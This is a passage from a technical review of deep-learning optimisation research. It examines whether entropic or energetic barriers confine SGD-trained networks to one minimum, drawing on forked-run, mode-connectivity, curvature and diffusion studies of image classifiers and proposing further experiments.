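where β is again the momentum. They tested the scale on the same type of network and data, a Wide ResNet-16-4 trained on CIFAR-10. One schedule divided the learning rate by five at each stage, a second multiplied the batch size by five instead, and a third mixed the two. The training losses were almost identical throughout. The momentum term held less exactly. Raising the momentum from 0.9 to 0.98 and enlarging the batch to compensate lowered the median test accuracy from 94.2 to 93.5 per cent.

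The test has a noise level of 0.02/16, or 0.00125. The original training starts at 0.1/(256 × 0.1), or about 0.0039, and falls from there.

| Epochs of original training | Learning rate | Noise level | Noise in the test, relative to this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0.1 | 0.0039 | 0.32 |
| 61–120 | 0.02 | 0.00078 | 1.6 |
| 121–160 | 0.004 | 0.00016 | 8 |
| 161–180 | 0.0008 | 0.000031 | 40 |
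| 181–200 | 0.00016 | 0.0000063 | 200 |

The noise in the test is therefore about a third of that at the start of ordinary training and 200 times that at the end. At the same point on the path, the entropic push late in ordinary training would be about 200 times weaker than in the test. The steps are also shorter, since the final learning rate is equivalent to 0.0016 without momentum, so the drift per step would be 2,500 times smaller than in the test. The roughly 3,900 steps in the last 20 epochs would move a network about as far as one or two steps of the test.

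These ratios apply to a fixed place in the landscape, so they leave out the fading of SGD noise as the loss approaches zero. That fading also affects the test, which takes place on a path of very low loss. The ratios still limit what the uphill drift means for ordinary training. The slope of the loss does not shrink with the learning rate, so a push 200 times weaker could easily fail to overcome a rise that the push in the test overcomes. If so, a network at the end of the path would slide slowly inwards during the last epochs, as far as the second pivot. The drift experiment is most relevant to the first 120 epochs, when the noise is similar to that in the test or stronger.

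### One path, and a network tied to it

All the released networks were on one path between one pair of minima, and projected SGD measures only the part of the push that points along that path. A free network can respond in every soft direction, and the nearest flat region may lie off the path and belong to neither end. For example, noise tends to enlarge the weights in front of normalisation layers, because this lowers the curvature. If the weights are smaller in the middle of the path than at its ends, projection turns this growth into movement towards an end, while a free network could enlarge its weights without moving towards either end.

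The experiment also lacks a control path with constant curvature. Projecting onto a chain of segments could itself produce some drift, since the path bends and its segments differ in length. A path with the same loss profile but constant curvature would reveal this effect. A path that gets flatter towards the middle would be an even stronger test of the theory, because networks released on it should drift inwards.

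The runs did not measure how often networks cross the barrier. Estimating the chance of getting past the middle would require releasing many networks at increasing distances along the path and counting how many reach the far end before returning to the start. The point from which half of them do so would mark the top of the barrier, which may not be where the curvature peaks if the loss varies along the path.

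## Forked training runs: how long each kind of barrier lasts

Ordinary training begins at random parameters, and chance events such as the order of the training images affect where it ends. Researchers fork a run to find out how long such events can still change the outcome. They train one network up to a chosen splitting epoch k, copy it, and train the copies to the end with different data orders. If the finished copies, or siblings, lie on opposite sides of a barrier, the noise after epoch k was enough to separate them.

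### The loss barrier disappears early

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues developed this test for image classifiers in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). They trained the copies with different data orders and different random changes to the images, such as flips. They then evaluated 30 evenly spaced networks on the straight line between two trained copies. They defined the barrier as the highest classification error on the line minus the average error of the two ends. They averaged it over nine combinations of initial parameters and data orders, and treated anything below two percentage points as no barrier.

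When the runs split at the very start, the error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, a small network trained to recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST data set. Later splits gave lower barriers. The table shows the earliest split that gave no barrier in test error. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

| Network and data | Earliest split without a barrier | Share of training |
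|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Start of training | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

For ResNet-20, 2,000 steps are about five epochs. Training error gives the same result for the three smaller networks. For ResNet-50 the barrier in training error lasts longer, and for Inception-v3 it was still present at the latest split that Frankle and colleagues tried.

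Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which alone might explain the result. Frankle and colleagues checked this for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training each copy for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate reset to its initial value. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs, so the result depends on the network's state at the split rather than the training time left.

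Forked runs have since become a standard tool. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes them as a basic way to analyse training, in which researchers vary a single factor after the split. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025), for example, keeps the noise the same and varies the data.

### Adding curvature to the test

Di Carlo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the line between siblings as well as the loss. To compare the two profiles, they defined the instability of each quantity as its highest value on the line divided by its lowest:

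$$I_L=\frac{\max L}{\min L},\qquad I_\lambda=\frac{\max \lambda_{\max}}{\min \lambda_{\max}}$$

An instability of 1 means the quantity is constant along the line. Frankle and colleagues measured instability differently, by subtracting error rates.

The loss on the line falls rapidly as the splitting epoch increases, and the bump in the loss fades before the bump in curvature. The loss has higher instability than the curvature for early splits but lower instability for later ones. ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 show the same reversal on CIFAR-100. Di Carlo and colleagues infer that training has two phases: energetic forces dominate early and bring the network into a region of low loss, while entropic forces contribute relatively more to its final position.

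The measurement supports only the narrower claim that siblings splitting after the loss barrier has disappeared can still have a stretch of higher curvature between them. The two ratios don't include the quantities needed to tell whether that stretch kept the siblings apart, or whether entropy matters more as training goes on.

### Why the two ratios cross

Cross-entropy alone would produce much of the observed pattern. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class the same probability on every image and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If the outputs are equally sensitive to the parameters everywhere on the line, the curvature is roughly proportional to 1 − Σpⱼ², where pⱼ are the ten probabilities. In the table, the assumed probability of the correct class is 98 per cent at both ends of the line.

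| Probability of the correct class at the peak | Loss ratio | Curvature ratio at constant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114 | 23 |
| 50% | 34 | 18 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 97% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The loss ratio is much larger for high barriers because 1 − Σpⱼ² never exceeds 0.9, whereas the loss has no upper limit. For low barriers the two ratios are almost equal, so a small rise in sensitivity is enough to make the curvature ratio the larger one. The reversal is therefore evidence that the outputs become more sensitive between late-splitting siblings, but the epoch at which the curves cross is not when one force overtakes the other.

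Some of the extra sensitivity could arise because averaging shortens the weight vector, and smaller weights in front of a normalisation layer raise the curvature. At the midpoint of two equally long weight vectors separated by an angle φ, this effect multiplies the curvature by 1/cos²(φ/2), which is 2 at 90 degrees, 1.33 at 60 degrees and 1.07 at 30 degrees. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, measured this angle in forked ResNet-20 runs and found that it is smaller for later splits. Shrinking weights would therefore produce a curvature bump that fades gradually as k increases, even without a loss barrier. Rescaling the midpoint weights to their length at the ends before measuring the curvature would remove this contribution.

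A ratio of maximum to minimum also exceeds 1 when the profile has a dip instead of a bump, or when the estimates are noisy. If the true profile were flat and each of eleven eigenvalue estimates had an independent error of 5 per cent, the ratio would average about 1.17. Di Carlo and colleagues plot the profiles and see a bump, so noise does not account for their result, but it does make it harder to tell at which splitting epoch the bump disappears.

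### Barrier heights in common units

Comparing the two barriers requires expressing both as a rise in free energy. Under white noise, the entropic part depends on every stiff direction, whereas the instability depends only on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, the entropic part is η/(4B(1 − β)) times the rise in the Hessian's trace, where η is the learning rate, B the batch size and β the momentum.

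Suppose the loss rises from 0.020 to 0.022 between two siblings and the trace rises from 100 to 200. The instabilities would be 1.1 for the loss and 2 for the trace, so curvature would seem to matter much more. The next table converts the rise in the trace into units of loss, using the standard schedule of Di Carlo and colleagues and their batch size of 256. The last column assumes noise 49 times weaker, as in the earlier two-class example where the network is 98 per cent confident.

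| Epochs | Learning rate | Entropic term | Entropic term with weaker noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.0020 |
| 61–120 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 121–160 | 0.004 | 0.0039 | 0.00008 |
| 161–180 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.00002 |
| 181–200 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 | 0.000003 |

The rise in loss is 0.002 throughout. At full noise strength, the entropic term is larger than this rise until epoch 160 and smaller afterwards. With the weaker noise, it matches the rise only in the first 60 epochs. Entropy therefore matters less along a fixed line as training proceeds, although both instabilities stay the same. White noise leads to the same conclusion, because cooling raises only the energetic barrier relative to the temperature.

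The noise fades as the network learns its data, as well as because of the learning rate. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) analyses networks without non-linear functions, which learn the main patterns in their data one after another. Under its simplifying assumptions, the noise along each pattern peaks before the network has fully learned it, then decays to zero. Real classifiers may not follow this exactly, but their noise also weakens as they fit the training images.

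Di Carlo and colleagues could still be right about late splits for a different reason. If the loss barrier vanishes completely, a curvature bump is the only barrier left on the line, however weak its push. The relevant period may also be earlier than "late in training" suggests. Frankle and colleagues found that the loss barrier of ResNet-20 was gone after about five epochs. A curvature bump still present at a splitting epoch of 20 or 30 would have lasted much longer than the loss barrier, but training at that epoch would still have the highest learning rate and strong noise. The copies only start to differ at the splitting epoch, and the forces that separate them act during the epochs that follow.

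The curvature profile, however, comes from networks that had finished training. By then, each sibling had had time to reach a flatter region at its own end of the line, while no network had trained in the middle. The curvature bump may therefore have grown after the siblings separated, in which case it did not cause the separation.

The results also depend on measuring along a straight line. Frankle and colleagues expect curved low-loss paths to connect all their networks, including those that split at the start. Di Carlo and colleagues' curved paths had no loss barrier, but the curvature bump remained. A network could therefore go around an early loss barrier on the straight line. The energetic phase may come before the entropic one more because of the use of straight lines than because of the barriers that training meets.

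A direct comparison would require following the siblings as they separate. Researchers could save both copies at regular intervals, let points on the line between them relax at right angles to it until they reach the valley floor, and measure the loss, the stiff part of the spectrum and the gradient noise there. A check that needs less compute would be to start copies near the middle and train them with projected SGD at that epoch's learning rate. Di Carlo and colleagues used projected SGD only on an AutoNEB path, so the entropic push between siblings has only been inferred from curvature.

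### Ridges between siblings

Singh and colleagues tracked the loss barrier over time by forking ResNet-20 runs on CIFAR-10 at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 of 160 and measuring the training error on the line between the copies as they trained. After a split at epoch 0, a wide stretch of high error separated the copies throughout training. After a split a few epochs later, the copies at first moved downhill together, but a lower ridge appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs and lasted to the end. After a split at epoch 15, only a small bump separated them.

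Singh and colleagues compare this to two hikers coming down a foggy mountain. If they part near the top, they may descend on different sides, but if they part lower down, they are already on the same side and only smaller ridges can separate them. In support of this picture, the direction from one sibling to the other settles sooner when the split is early. The barrier between finished siblings therefore starts to form soon after the split, and the same could be true of the curvature bump.

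They also derived a formula for the height of the loss barrier. It approximates the loss around each sibling by a parabola and combines the two estimates. At the midpoint the result is

$$\text{barrier}\approx\frac{1}{16}\,\Delta^{\top}(H_1+H_2)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference between the siblings' parameters, and H₁ and H₂ are the Hessians at the two ends. Siblings have a high barrier if they are far apart in directions that are stiff at the ends. If they differ only in soft directions, the barrier is low even at a large distance.

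The formula is an extrapolation, and its predictions can be far from the true barrier height. Singh and colleagues illustrate barriers with the one-parameter loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1. Its curvature is 8 at both minima, so the formula predicts a barrier of 4, but the true height is 1. For the forked ResNet-20 runs, they found that the predictions were roughly the right size. The predictions were closer when they interpolated one layer of a ResNet-18 at a time and kept the other layers fixed.

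*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, an invited talk at ICML in 2026, presents the same approach and stresses the "critical role played by curvature" in the height of barriers. Its abstract leaves a mathematical definition of ridges, as maxima of the loss under some restriction, to future work. The formula uses the curvature at the two ends, in the direction of the line between them, to predict how far the loss rises in between. An entropic barrier depends instead on the curvature across the path, and can exist where the formula gives zero. The work on ridges is therefore evidence about energetic barriers, and neither supports nor contradicts the claim that entropic ones last longer.

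### Small changes early in training

Forked runs with different data orders add fresh noise at every step after the split, so they cannot show whether the copies separate because the noise keeps pushing them apart or because training magnifies a small initial difference. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise by copying a network, changing one copy's parameters once, and then training both copies with identical batches and image augmentations.

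Near the start of training, a change of 0.01 per cent of the network's initial scale was enough to produce a large loss barrier between two trained copies of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Changing even a single weight was enough. The same changes had a much smaller effect after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10 per cent of the initial scale still produced a barrier. Reordering the hidden units to match the two networks did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than rearranged versions of the same one.

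Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially. Larger batches, slower learning-rate warmup and a wider, shallower network all made training more stable, while Adam and weight decay made it less stable. In some tests with language models, more pre-training made later fine-tuning more sensitive to small changes.

Di Carlo and colleagues cite this work to argue that even a small entropic force could have a large effect on where a network ends up. That is plausible near the start of training, but any other small influence, including a change to one weight, could have just as large an effect then. Small influences also matter most in the period that Di Carlo and colleagues assign to energetic forces. Later, when they expect entropy to matter more, a single small push no longer moves the network into a region separated by a loss barrier, so an entropic force would have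 to act steadily over many steps.

Kwok and colleagues did not measure curvature between their copies. A change too small to create a loss barrier might still leave the copies on opposite sides of a curvature bump. Measuring the spectrum between copies trained with identical noise, and varying when the change is made, would show how late in training a small change can still lead to such a bump.

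## Observation: whether ordinary training moves between minima

Projected SGD holds a network on a chosen path, while ordinary training, or free SGD, can move it in any direction. Di Carlo and colleagues start from the premise that free SGD stays near one minimum, and they cite the 2019 journal version of *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues, 2018) for it. That study supports the premise only in part. Its large networks kept moving after their loss had fallen almost to zero, and the one network that looked trapped was too small to fit its training data.

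### Diffusion at the bottom of the landscape

When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, its molecules can stay stuck in a disordered arrangement for a very long time. Baity-Jesi and colleagues asked whether training gets stuck in poor minima in a similar way. They trained four types of network on standard image data sets, including a small convolutional network with about 60,000 weights and a ResNet-18 with about 20 million. They kept the learning rate constant and in most cases continued long after the network classified every training image correctly. To follow the motion, they measured the mean-square displacement of the M weights between a waiting time t_w and a later time:

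$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[w_i(t_w+t)-w_i(t_w)\bigr]^2$$

They compared this with the 3-spin model, a standard model of a glass, after a sudden drop in temperature. The displacement in the glass rises to a plateau because the system can move only a short way within its current minimum. The longer the time since the drop in temperature, the later the system leaves the plateau.

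The networks also moved more and more slowly while their loss was falling, but this ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. When Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided the displacement by the current strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different waiting times coincided. The curves at first grew in proportion to time, as in free diffusion, and had no plateau. A network with one very wide hidden layer, similar to a design for which theory rules out loss barriers, slowed down in the same way, so Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing number of soft directions. When they cut that network's hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, its loss stayed above zero and its displacement curves looked like those of a glass.

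The evidence is less clear for networks like those of Di Carlo and colleagues. The ResNet-18 runs were too short to fully reach the final stage. In deeper ResNets and Wide ResNets, the displacement grew at the right rate, but the curves did not coincide as well.

Free diffusion on average is also compatible with an entropic barrier, because the displacement is averaged over all the weights and confinement in a few directions barely changes it. If a network with 60,000 weights diffused equally in all directions except 100 in which it could not move, its displacement would be only 0.2 per cent smaller. Baity-Jesi and colleagues also did not check whether a network had reached a different minimum. Their result is evidence against trapping in a small region, but it does not show whether free training ever travels from one end of a low-loss path to the other.

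### Barriers between one step and the next

In *A Walk with SGD*, Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) looked for barriers on a much finer scale. They trained image classifiers with plain SGD and computed the full training loss at ten evenly spaced points between the parameters before and after each update. They counted a crossing whenever the loss at one of these points was higher than at both ends of the step. The table gives the number of crossings in 450 steps.

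| Network and data | Epoch 1 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 25 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0 | 3 | 5 | – |

Even at epoch 100, only about 3 to 5 per cent of steps crossed a barrier. During most steps the loss fell and then rose again, so Xing and colleagues conclude that SGD bounces between the walls of a valley at some height above its floor. Halving the learning rate of VGG-11 reduced this height from 0.0625 to 0.0102 in the first epoch, and from 0.0025 to 0.0011 in the hundredth. The lowest loss within each step rose and fell from one step to the next during SGD, but fell smoothly with full-batch gradient descent. Xing and colleagues interpret the rises as barriers on the valley floor, which SGD passes over because it travels above them.

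This test could miss a slow crossing. Suppose a step moves a distance a in a stiff direction with curvature 100, and a distance b over the top of a pass, where the curvature is −1. The second derivative of the loss along the step is then proportional to 100a² − b², so the loss shows a dip instead of a barrier unless b is more than ten times a. Since SGD's noise is strongest in the stiff directions, many steps over a pass would look like ordinary bounces between walls.

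The rises in the floor are also uncertain. The lowest point on a step is the floor in only one direction, and the network is usually some distance from the floor in many others. Random changes in those distances would make the floor appear to rise and fall even in a level valley.

With a small learning rate, SGD stays close to the valley floor, so Xing and colleagues expected it to meet the barriers there and cross them, but it did not. They suggest that it probably finds other directions in which it can continue without the loss increasing, which is consistent with a connected region of low loss. Their measurements cannot detect an entropic barrier, because the loss does not rise along the way through one.

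### When a run commits to one valley

In *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly examined which valley a network is in at each stage of training. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images, always from the same initial parameters. They did 20 runs for each combination of learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.1, and batch size, from 10 to the full 1,000 images.

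The similarity between two trained networks was measured as the number of test images that both misclassify divided by the number that at least one misclassifies. This measure does not depend on the order of the hidden units. The loss hardly rose along the straight line between two networks with a similarity of 0.95, but a pair with a similarity of 0.625 had a pronounced barrier. Across many pairs, a linear fit to similarity accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in barrier height.

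Runs with more noise ended in less similar solutions. This alone does not show barrier crossing, because runs from the same starting point differ only through their noise. But the best solutions from noisier runs were also flatter and more accurate on new images. Yang and colleagues define flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. For those ten directions, the entropic term for white noise depends on the product of the same eigenvalues, so doubling the flatness lowers that term by 3.5T.

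They then took one run with a learning rate of 0.05 and a batch size of 50, which makes an epoch 20 steps. At various points they copied the network and continued training the copy with full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. Without batch noise, each copy should descend into the valley SGD occupied when the copy was made. Copies from about step 20 reached sharp solutions with a high test loss. Later copies reached flatter and better solutions, which became steadily more alike. Copies made after what Yang and colleagues call the freezing time all reached nearly the same solution.

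In the first version of the paper, the freezing time is the first step at which the training loss falls below 0.1. This time multiplied by the learning rate grows with the noise. That result partly follows from the definition, because noise keeps a network above the valley floor, which delays the fall in loss. A freezing time based on how similar the copies are would show more directly when a network settles into one valley.

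Yang and colleagues conclude that SGD repeatedly jumps out of sharp valleys before it freezes. The branches would look similar if the network had not yet entered a valley and was still drifting on the slope above where the valleys divide. Interpolating between earlier and later states of the same run would help distinguish these explanations. Wei and Schwab provide some evidence. They built chains of full-batch solutions from single runs and found that the loss stayed low along them after the first few epochs. Two branches can therefore end in different solutions even if at least one route between them has no loss barrier.

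A more controlled experiment complicates the link between noise and flatness. In *Charting the Topography of the Neural Network Landscape with Thermal-Like Noise*, Jules, Brener and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 900 parameters to fit random labels on 300 random inputs, using full-batch descent plus white noise of known temperature T instead of the usual training. The Hessian eigenvalues along these runs grew in proportion to T, so hotter networks occupied sharper regions. Jules and colleagues explain this by the shape of the cross-entropy loss, which rises roughly exponentially away from the low-loss region. If the loss has the form e^{kx}, its curvature is k² times the loss, so curvature increases as the loss does.

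The two results are compatible because Jules and colleagues measured curvature while the noise was acting and Yang and colleagues measured it after training converged. But exponential walls matter for the measurements of Di Carlo and colleagues, who estimated curvature at points of very low loss. A network moving with realistic noise reaches higher parts of the walls, where the rise in curvature towards the middle of the path could be larger or smaller than they measured.

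### Why more noise delays freezing

To explain their observations, Yang and colleagues built a loss with two parameters. One, y, measures the progress of training. The other, x, distinguishes two valleys that start together at y = 0 and move apart as y grows. The valleys always have the same depth, and the ridge between them lies at x = 0. As training proceeds, the ridge rises relative to the valley floors and both valleys become flatter. The noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, so flatter valleys also have weaker noise.

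A model's chance of leaving valley i depends on the height of the ridge, ΔL, divided by the noise strength across that valley, Dᵢ. In this model the ratio is

$$\frac{\Delta L(y)}{D_i(y)}=\frac{x_i^2}{2q}\left(\frac{y}{y+y_b}\right)^2$$

Here q is the overall noise level, proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, xᵢ is the valley's final distance from the ridge, and y_b sets how quickly the valleys separate. The flatter valley lies further from the ridge. With distances of 0.8 and 0.4 and q = 0.02, the ratio at y = y_b is 4 for the flat valley and 1 for the sharp one, and late in training the ratios approach 16 and 4. The average wait before leaving grows roughly exponentially with the ratio, so models can still leave the sharp valley after they have almost stopped leaving the flat one. Eventually the waits become too long in both valleys, and each model stays in the valley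 it is in.

Doubling q halves both ratios, so a noisier model can keep crossing the ridge for longer and freezes later in training. At any fixed stage, however, more noise brings the odds between the valleys closer to even. If all models froze when the ratio in the sharp valley reached the same value c, these two effects would cancel. The ratio in the flat valley would then be γc, where γ = (x₁/x₂)², and the odds in favour of the flat valley would be about e^{(γ−1)c} at any noise level.

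Noise helps because c rises slowly with q. The balance between the valleys shifts more slowly in a noisier system, so fewer crossings are enough to keep up with it, and freezing occurs at a higher ratio. According to Yang and colleagues' formula, doubling the noise multiplies the odds by 2^{(γ−1)/2}, which is 2.8 for γ = 4, as in the example.

Most of this preference comes from the sharp valley's stronger noise, which carries models over the ridge more often, rather than from entropy in the sense of available volume. If the noise were white and equally strong in both valleys, the flat valley's only advantage would be its greater width, which would give odds of √γ, or 2 to 1 in the example. (Yang and colleagues give γ, or 4 to 1, because they treat every arrival at the ridge as a crossing, although a model there is more likely to fall down the steeper side.) When the noise follows the Hessian,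 the stationary distribution gives odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, at y = y_b. The two-valley model therefore produces both confinement and a preference for flatness with an energetic barrier alone.

Growing energy barriers and noise that weakens as the landscape flattens both contribute to freezing. The first version of the paper stresses the barriers, and the revised version stresses the noise. How much each contributes depends on a further constant, y_f, which controls how quickly the ridge reaches its full height. If y_f is a tenth of y_b, the ridge grows by only 21 per cent after y = y_b, while the noise across each valley still falls by a factor of 3.3, so late freezing would be mostly due to weaker noise. If y_f is close to y_b, the valleys hardly flatten and the growing ridge causes nearly all the freezing.

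Only one parameter distinguishes the valleys in the model, so every path between them crosses the ridge. The real network has thousands of parameters, and Yang and colleagues measured its barriers along straight lines, so curved low-loss paths could still join its solutions. Their experiment shows when a run becomes confined to one group of solutions, but not which kind of barrier keeps it there.

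### Four other explanations of confinement

Free training could stay near one minimum for reasons unrelated to entropic barriers. The table lists four such reasons and, for each, the change that should let a network move to another minimum if that reason alone were keeping it in place.

| What confines the network | What should let it travel |
|---|---|
| Entropic barrier | A wider route; more noise only speeds up all motion |
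| Loss barriers on the routes within reach | More noise, with a very large effect |
| Noise that fades during training | Noise that stays constant |
| Distances too long to diffuse | More training time |
| Instability of sharp regions | A lower learning rate |

The explanations based on loss barriers elsewhere, fading noise and long distances all predict that a network released on a level path with the noise switched on would wander equally in both directions. But Di Carlo and colleagues saw a persistent drift to the nearer end in repeated runs, so none of the three can account for their experiment. However, this drift matters in ordinary training only once the network has left a minimum and entered the path, and any of the three could prevent that.

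### Loss barriers on the routes within reach

AutoNEB finds a low-loss path between two minima by starting from both of them, whereas SGD has access only to the gradient at its current position. Such a path may therefore exist even if almost every route that random motion would take from a minimum leads uphill. A network confined by those slopes would face an energetic barrier in practice.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues observed diffusion, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Loss barriers on all sides should make the displacement plateau, as they do in a glass, but the displacement of the over-parametrised networks did not plateau. Those networks may still have diffused along directions of low curvature within one region and stopped at slopes that do not show up in the average displacement.

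Varying the noise would be a sharper test, because more noise makes energetic barriers much easier to cross but leaves the relative density in an entropic neck unchanged. Researchers could take a network after its freezing time, continue training it with several batch sizes at a fixed learning rate, and use full-batch branches to find out when it has changed valley. If the time this takes grows exponentially with batch size, that would indicate a loss barrier. If it is roughly proportional to batch size, that would be consistent with an entropic barrier or plain diffusion. Yang and colleagues describe branches from only a single run at one noise level, and used them to study when the network stops changing valley rather than how to free it afterwards. Mori and colleagues timed escapes from a minimum, but there was no second minimum to reach.

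### Noise that fades during training

A network that has almost stopped moving can stay where it is without a barrier. In Di Carlo and colleagues' schedule, repeated cuts in the learning rate end most random motion after 60 of 200 epochs. Noise can also fade at a constant learning rate. Xing and colleagues trained VGG-11 at a constant rate of 0.1, and the network's height above the valley floor still fell 25-fold between the first and the hundredth epoch. Part of that decline may reflect lower curvature, but gradients also shrink as a network fits its training images.

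If a trained network stays in its region only because the noise has faded, it should move to other minima when the noise returns. An entropic barrier should keep it in that region, although it would move more within it. Baity-Jesi and colleagues came close to this test by training networks at a constant learning rate. The networks kept moving, but the noise still weakened as the loss fell, and the measured displacement does not show which minimum a network is in.

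Frankle and colleagues found that resetting the learning rate and training forked copies for a full run did not raise the loss barriers between them. The extra time with strong noise therefore did not carry the copies across a loss barrier. The copies may still have moved past a bump in curvature, which would not show up in the error rate. Measuring the curvature between copies after such long runs would directly extend both experiments.

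Language models are useful for separating the two causes of fading noise. Pre-training usually goes through most of its text only once or a few times, so the training loss stays well above zero and the gradients of individual examples do not vanish. The noise would then weaken mainly because of the learning-rate schedule, and a run at a constant rate should keep diffusing. The studies by Baity-Jesi, Xing, Yang, Jules and their colleagues used only classifiers, so they cannot establish how language models behave.

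### Distances too long to diffuse

Random motion spreads over all the directions in which a network can move. Suppose a network has diffused a total distance of 50 units, the distance between the two VGG-16 networks of Garipov and colleagues, spread equally over a million soft directions. It then typically moves 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05 units, along any one of them. To move 50 units along that direction, it would have to diffuse a thousand times as far in total, which takes a million times as long. On these assumptions, no training run could follow a particular path to a particular minimum, even if the path were level and equally wide throughout.

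The real distances are harder to judge because a network could reach any of a vast number of other minima, many of which may be much closer in some direction. SGD also doesn't spread its noise equally in all directions. Xing and colleagues found that full-batch training with added white noise moved networks much further than SGD did in the same number of updates, which suggests that SGD's noise does little to move a network along soft directions. If so, long distances would be an even greater obstacle.

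Jules and colleagues measured a length that could serve as a unit for the distance between minima. In their small network, fluctuations in the loss lost half their correlation in a time inversely proportional to temperature, which corresponds to the same diffusion distance at every temperature. When the network diffused without a gradient, its loss stayed near the minimum up to about this distance and then rose by orders of magnitude. They did not look for a second minimum, so the number of these lengths between two minima is unknown.

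Networks released without projection tend to wander off the path, as expected from diffusion in a space with many soft directions. This casts doubt on the idea that only a path lies between the two end regions, though it does not contradict an entropic push.

A small change to the experiment of Di Carlo and colleagues would distinguish the effect of an entropic push from that of distance. Researchers could let a released network move freely and record the nearest point on the path at intervals, without moving the network there. Over many runs, the recorded position should drift towards the nearer end if an entropic push acts along the path, and should show no average drift if only distance matters. The paper's text describes positions only for projected runs.

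### Sharp regions that are unstable

Even with full batches, training will stay out of the middle of a low-loss path if the curvature there exceeds the stability limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Networks often train close to this limit. In the full-batch run of Xing and colleagues, VGG-11 began to bounce between opposite walls of the loss valley after about 15 steps. In a quadratic valley, this happens when the curvature is between 1/η and 2/η.

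Di Carlo and colleagues argue that the rise in curvature is not a by-product of how AutoNEB trained the pivots. The instability explanation works equally well if they are right, because it concerns how the curvature affects a moving network, not where the curvature comes from.

The clearest test is a full-batch run from the middle of the path, which Di Carlo and colleagues do not describe. Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test on their own network, though their purpose was to identify valleys. Their early branches used full batches at the same learning rate as SGD and converged to the sharper solutions that SGD later avoided. Full-batch descent could therefore remain in those valleys, so ordinary edge-of-stability behaviour does not explain why SGD ended elsewhere. They also argue that their mechanism favours flat minima when every valley is stable, and their two-valley model supports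 this.

Batch noise can create a different kind of instability, which Lei Wu and colleagues proposed in 2018 as an explanation of how SGD selects minima. Suppose that a network fits every example perfectly, but that the curvature in a stiff direction varies between examples, with mean λ and standard deviation s. For small displacements from the minimum, one SGD step with batch size B multiplies the average squared displacement by

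$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\frac{\eta^2 s^2}{B}$$

If this factor exceeds 1, the average squared displacement grows. For example, if a tenth of the examples have a curvature of 200 and the rest have none, then λ = 20 and s = 60. With η = 0.05, this λ is half the full-batch limit of 40. The factor is 0.9 for batches of 10 and 1.8 for batches of 5, so only the smaller batches drive the network out. The early branches of Yang and colleagues do not rule out this version, because they had no batch noise. The faster return with smaller batches that Di Carlo and colleagues observed does not rule it out either, because this instability also becomes stronger as batches shrink.

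The instability has a threshold, unlike the entropic push. In the example with batches of 5, lowering the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.03 reduces the factor from 1.8 to 0.81, so displacements shrink instead of growing. The same change would only weaken an entropic push. An experiment could distinguish the two by releasing networks from the same point on a path at progressively lower learning rates and measuring the drift per unit of effective time. The drift would decline gradually if the push were entropic, but stop suddenly if it came from the instability. The faster return at higher rates fits both explanations, and Di Carlo and colleagues report no threshold.

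## What entropic barriers imply for the single-valley picture

The single-valley picture combines claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a low-loss path exists between any two solutions that training finds. A stronger claim is that the path can be straight, at least after a suitable reordering of the neurons. Many accounts also claim that noisy training could travel along such a path in a realistic time. Entropic barriers contradict only this last claim, because they depend on how much low-loss space surrounds a path, and even a level, straight path can have very little.

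### Theorems that guarantee a path

The best support for the existence of a single valley comes from theorems about very wide networks. In *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, Nguyen (2019) studied sublevel sets, which contain all parameter settings whose training loss is at most a chosen value. If every sublevel set is connected, all the best solutions lie in one valley, and a continuous path joins any two networks without the loss exceeding the higher of their two losses.

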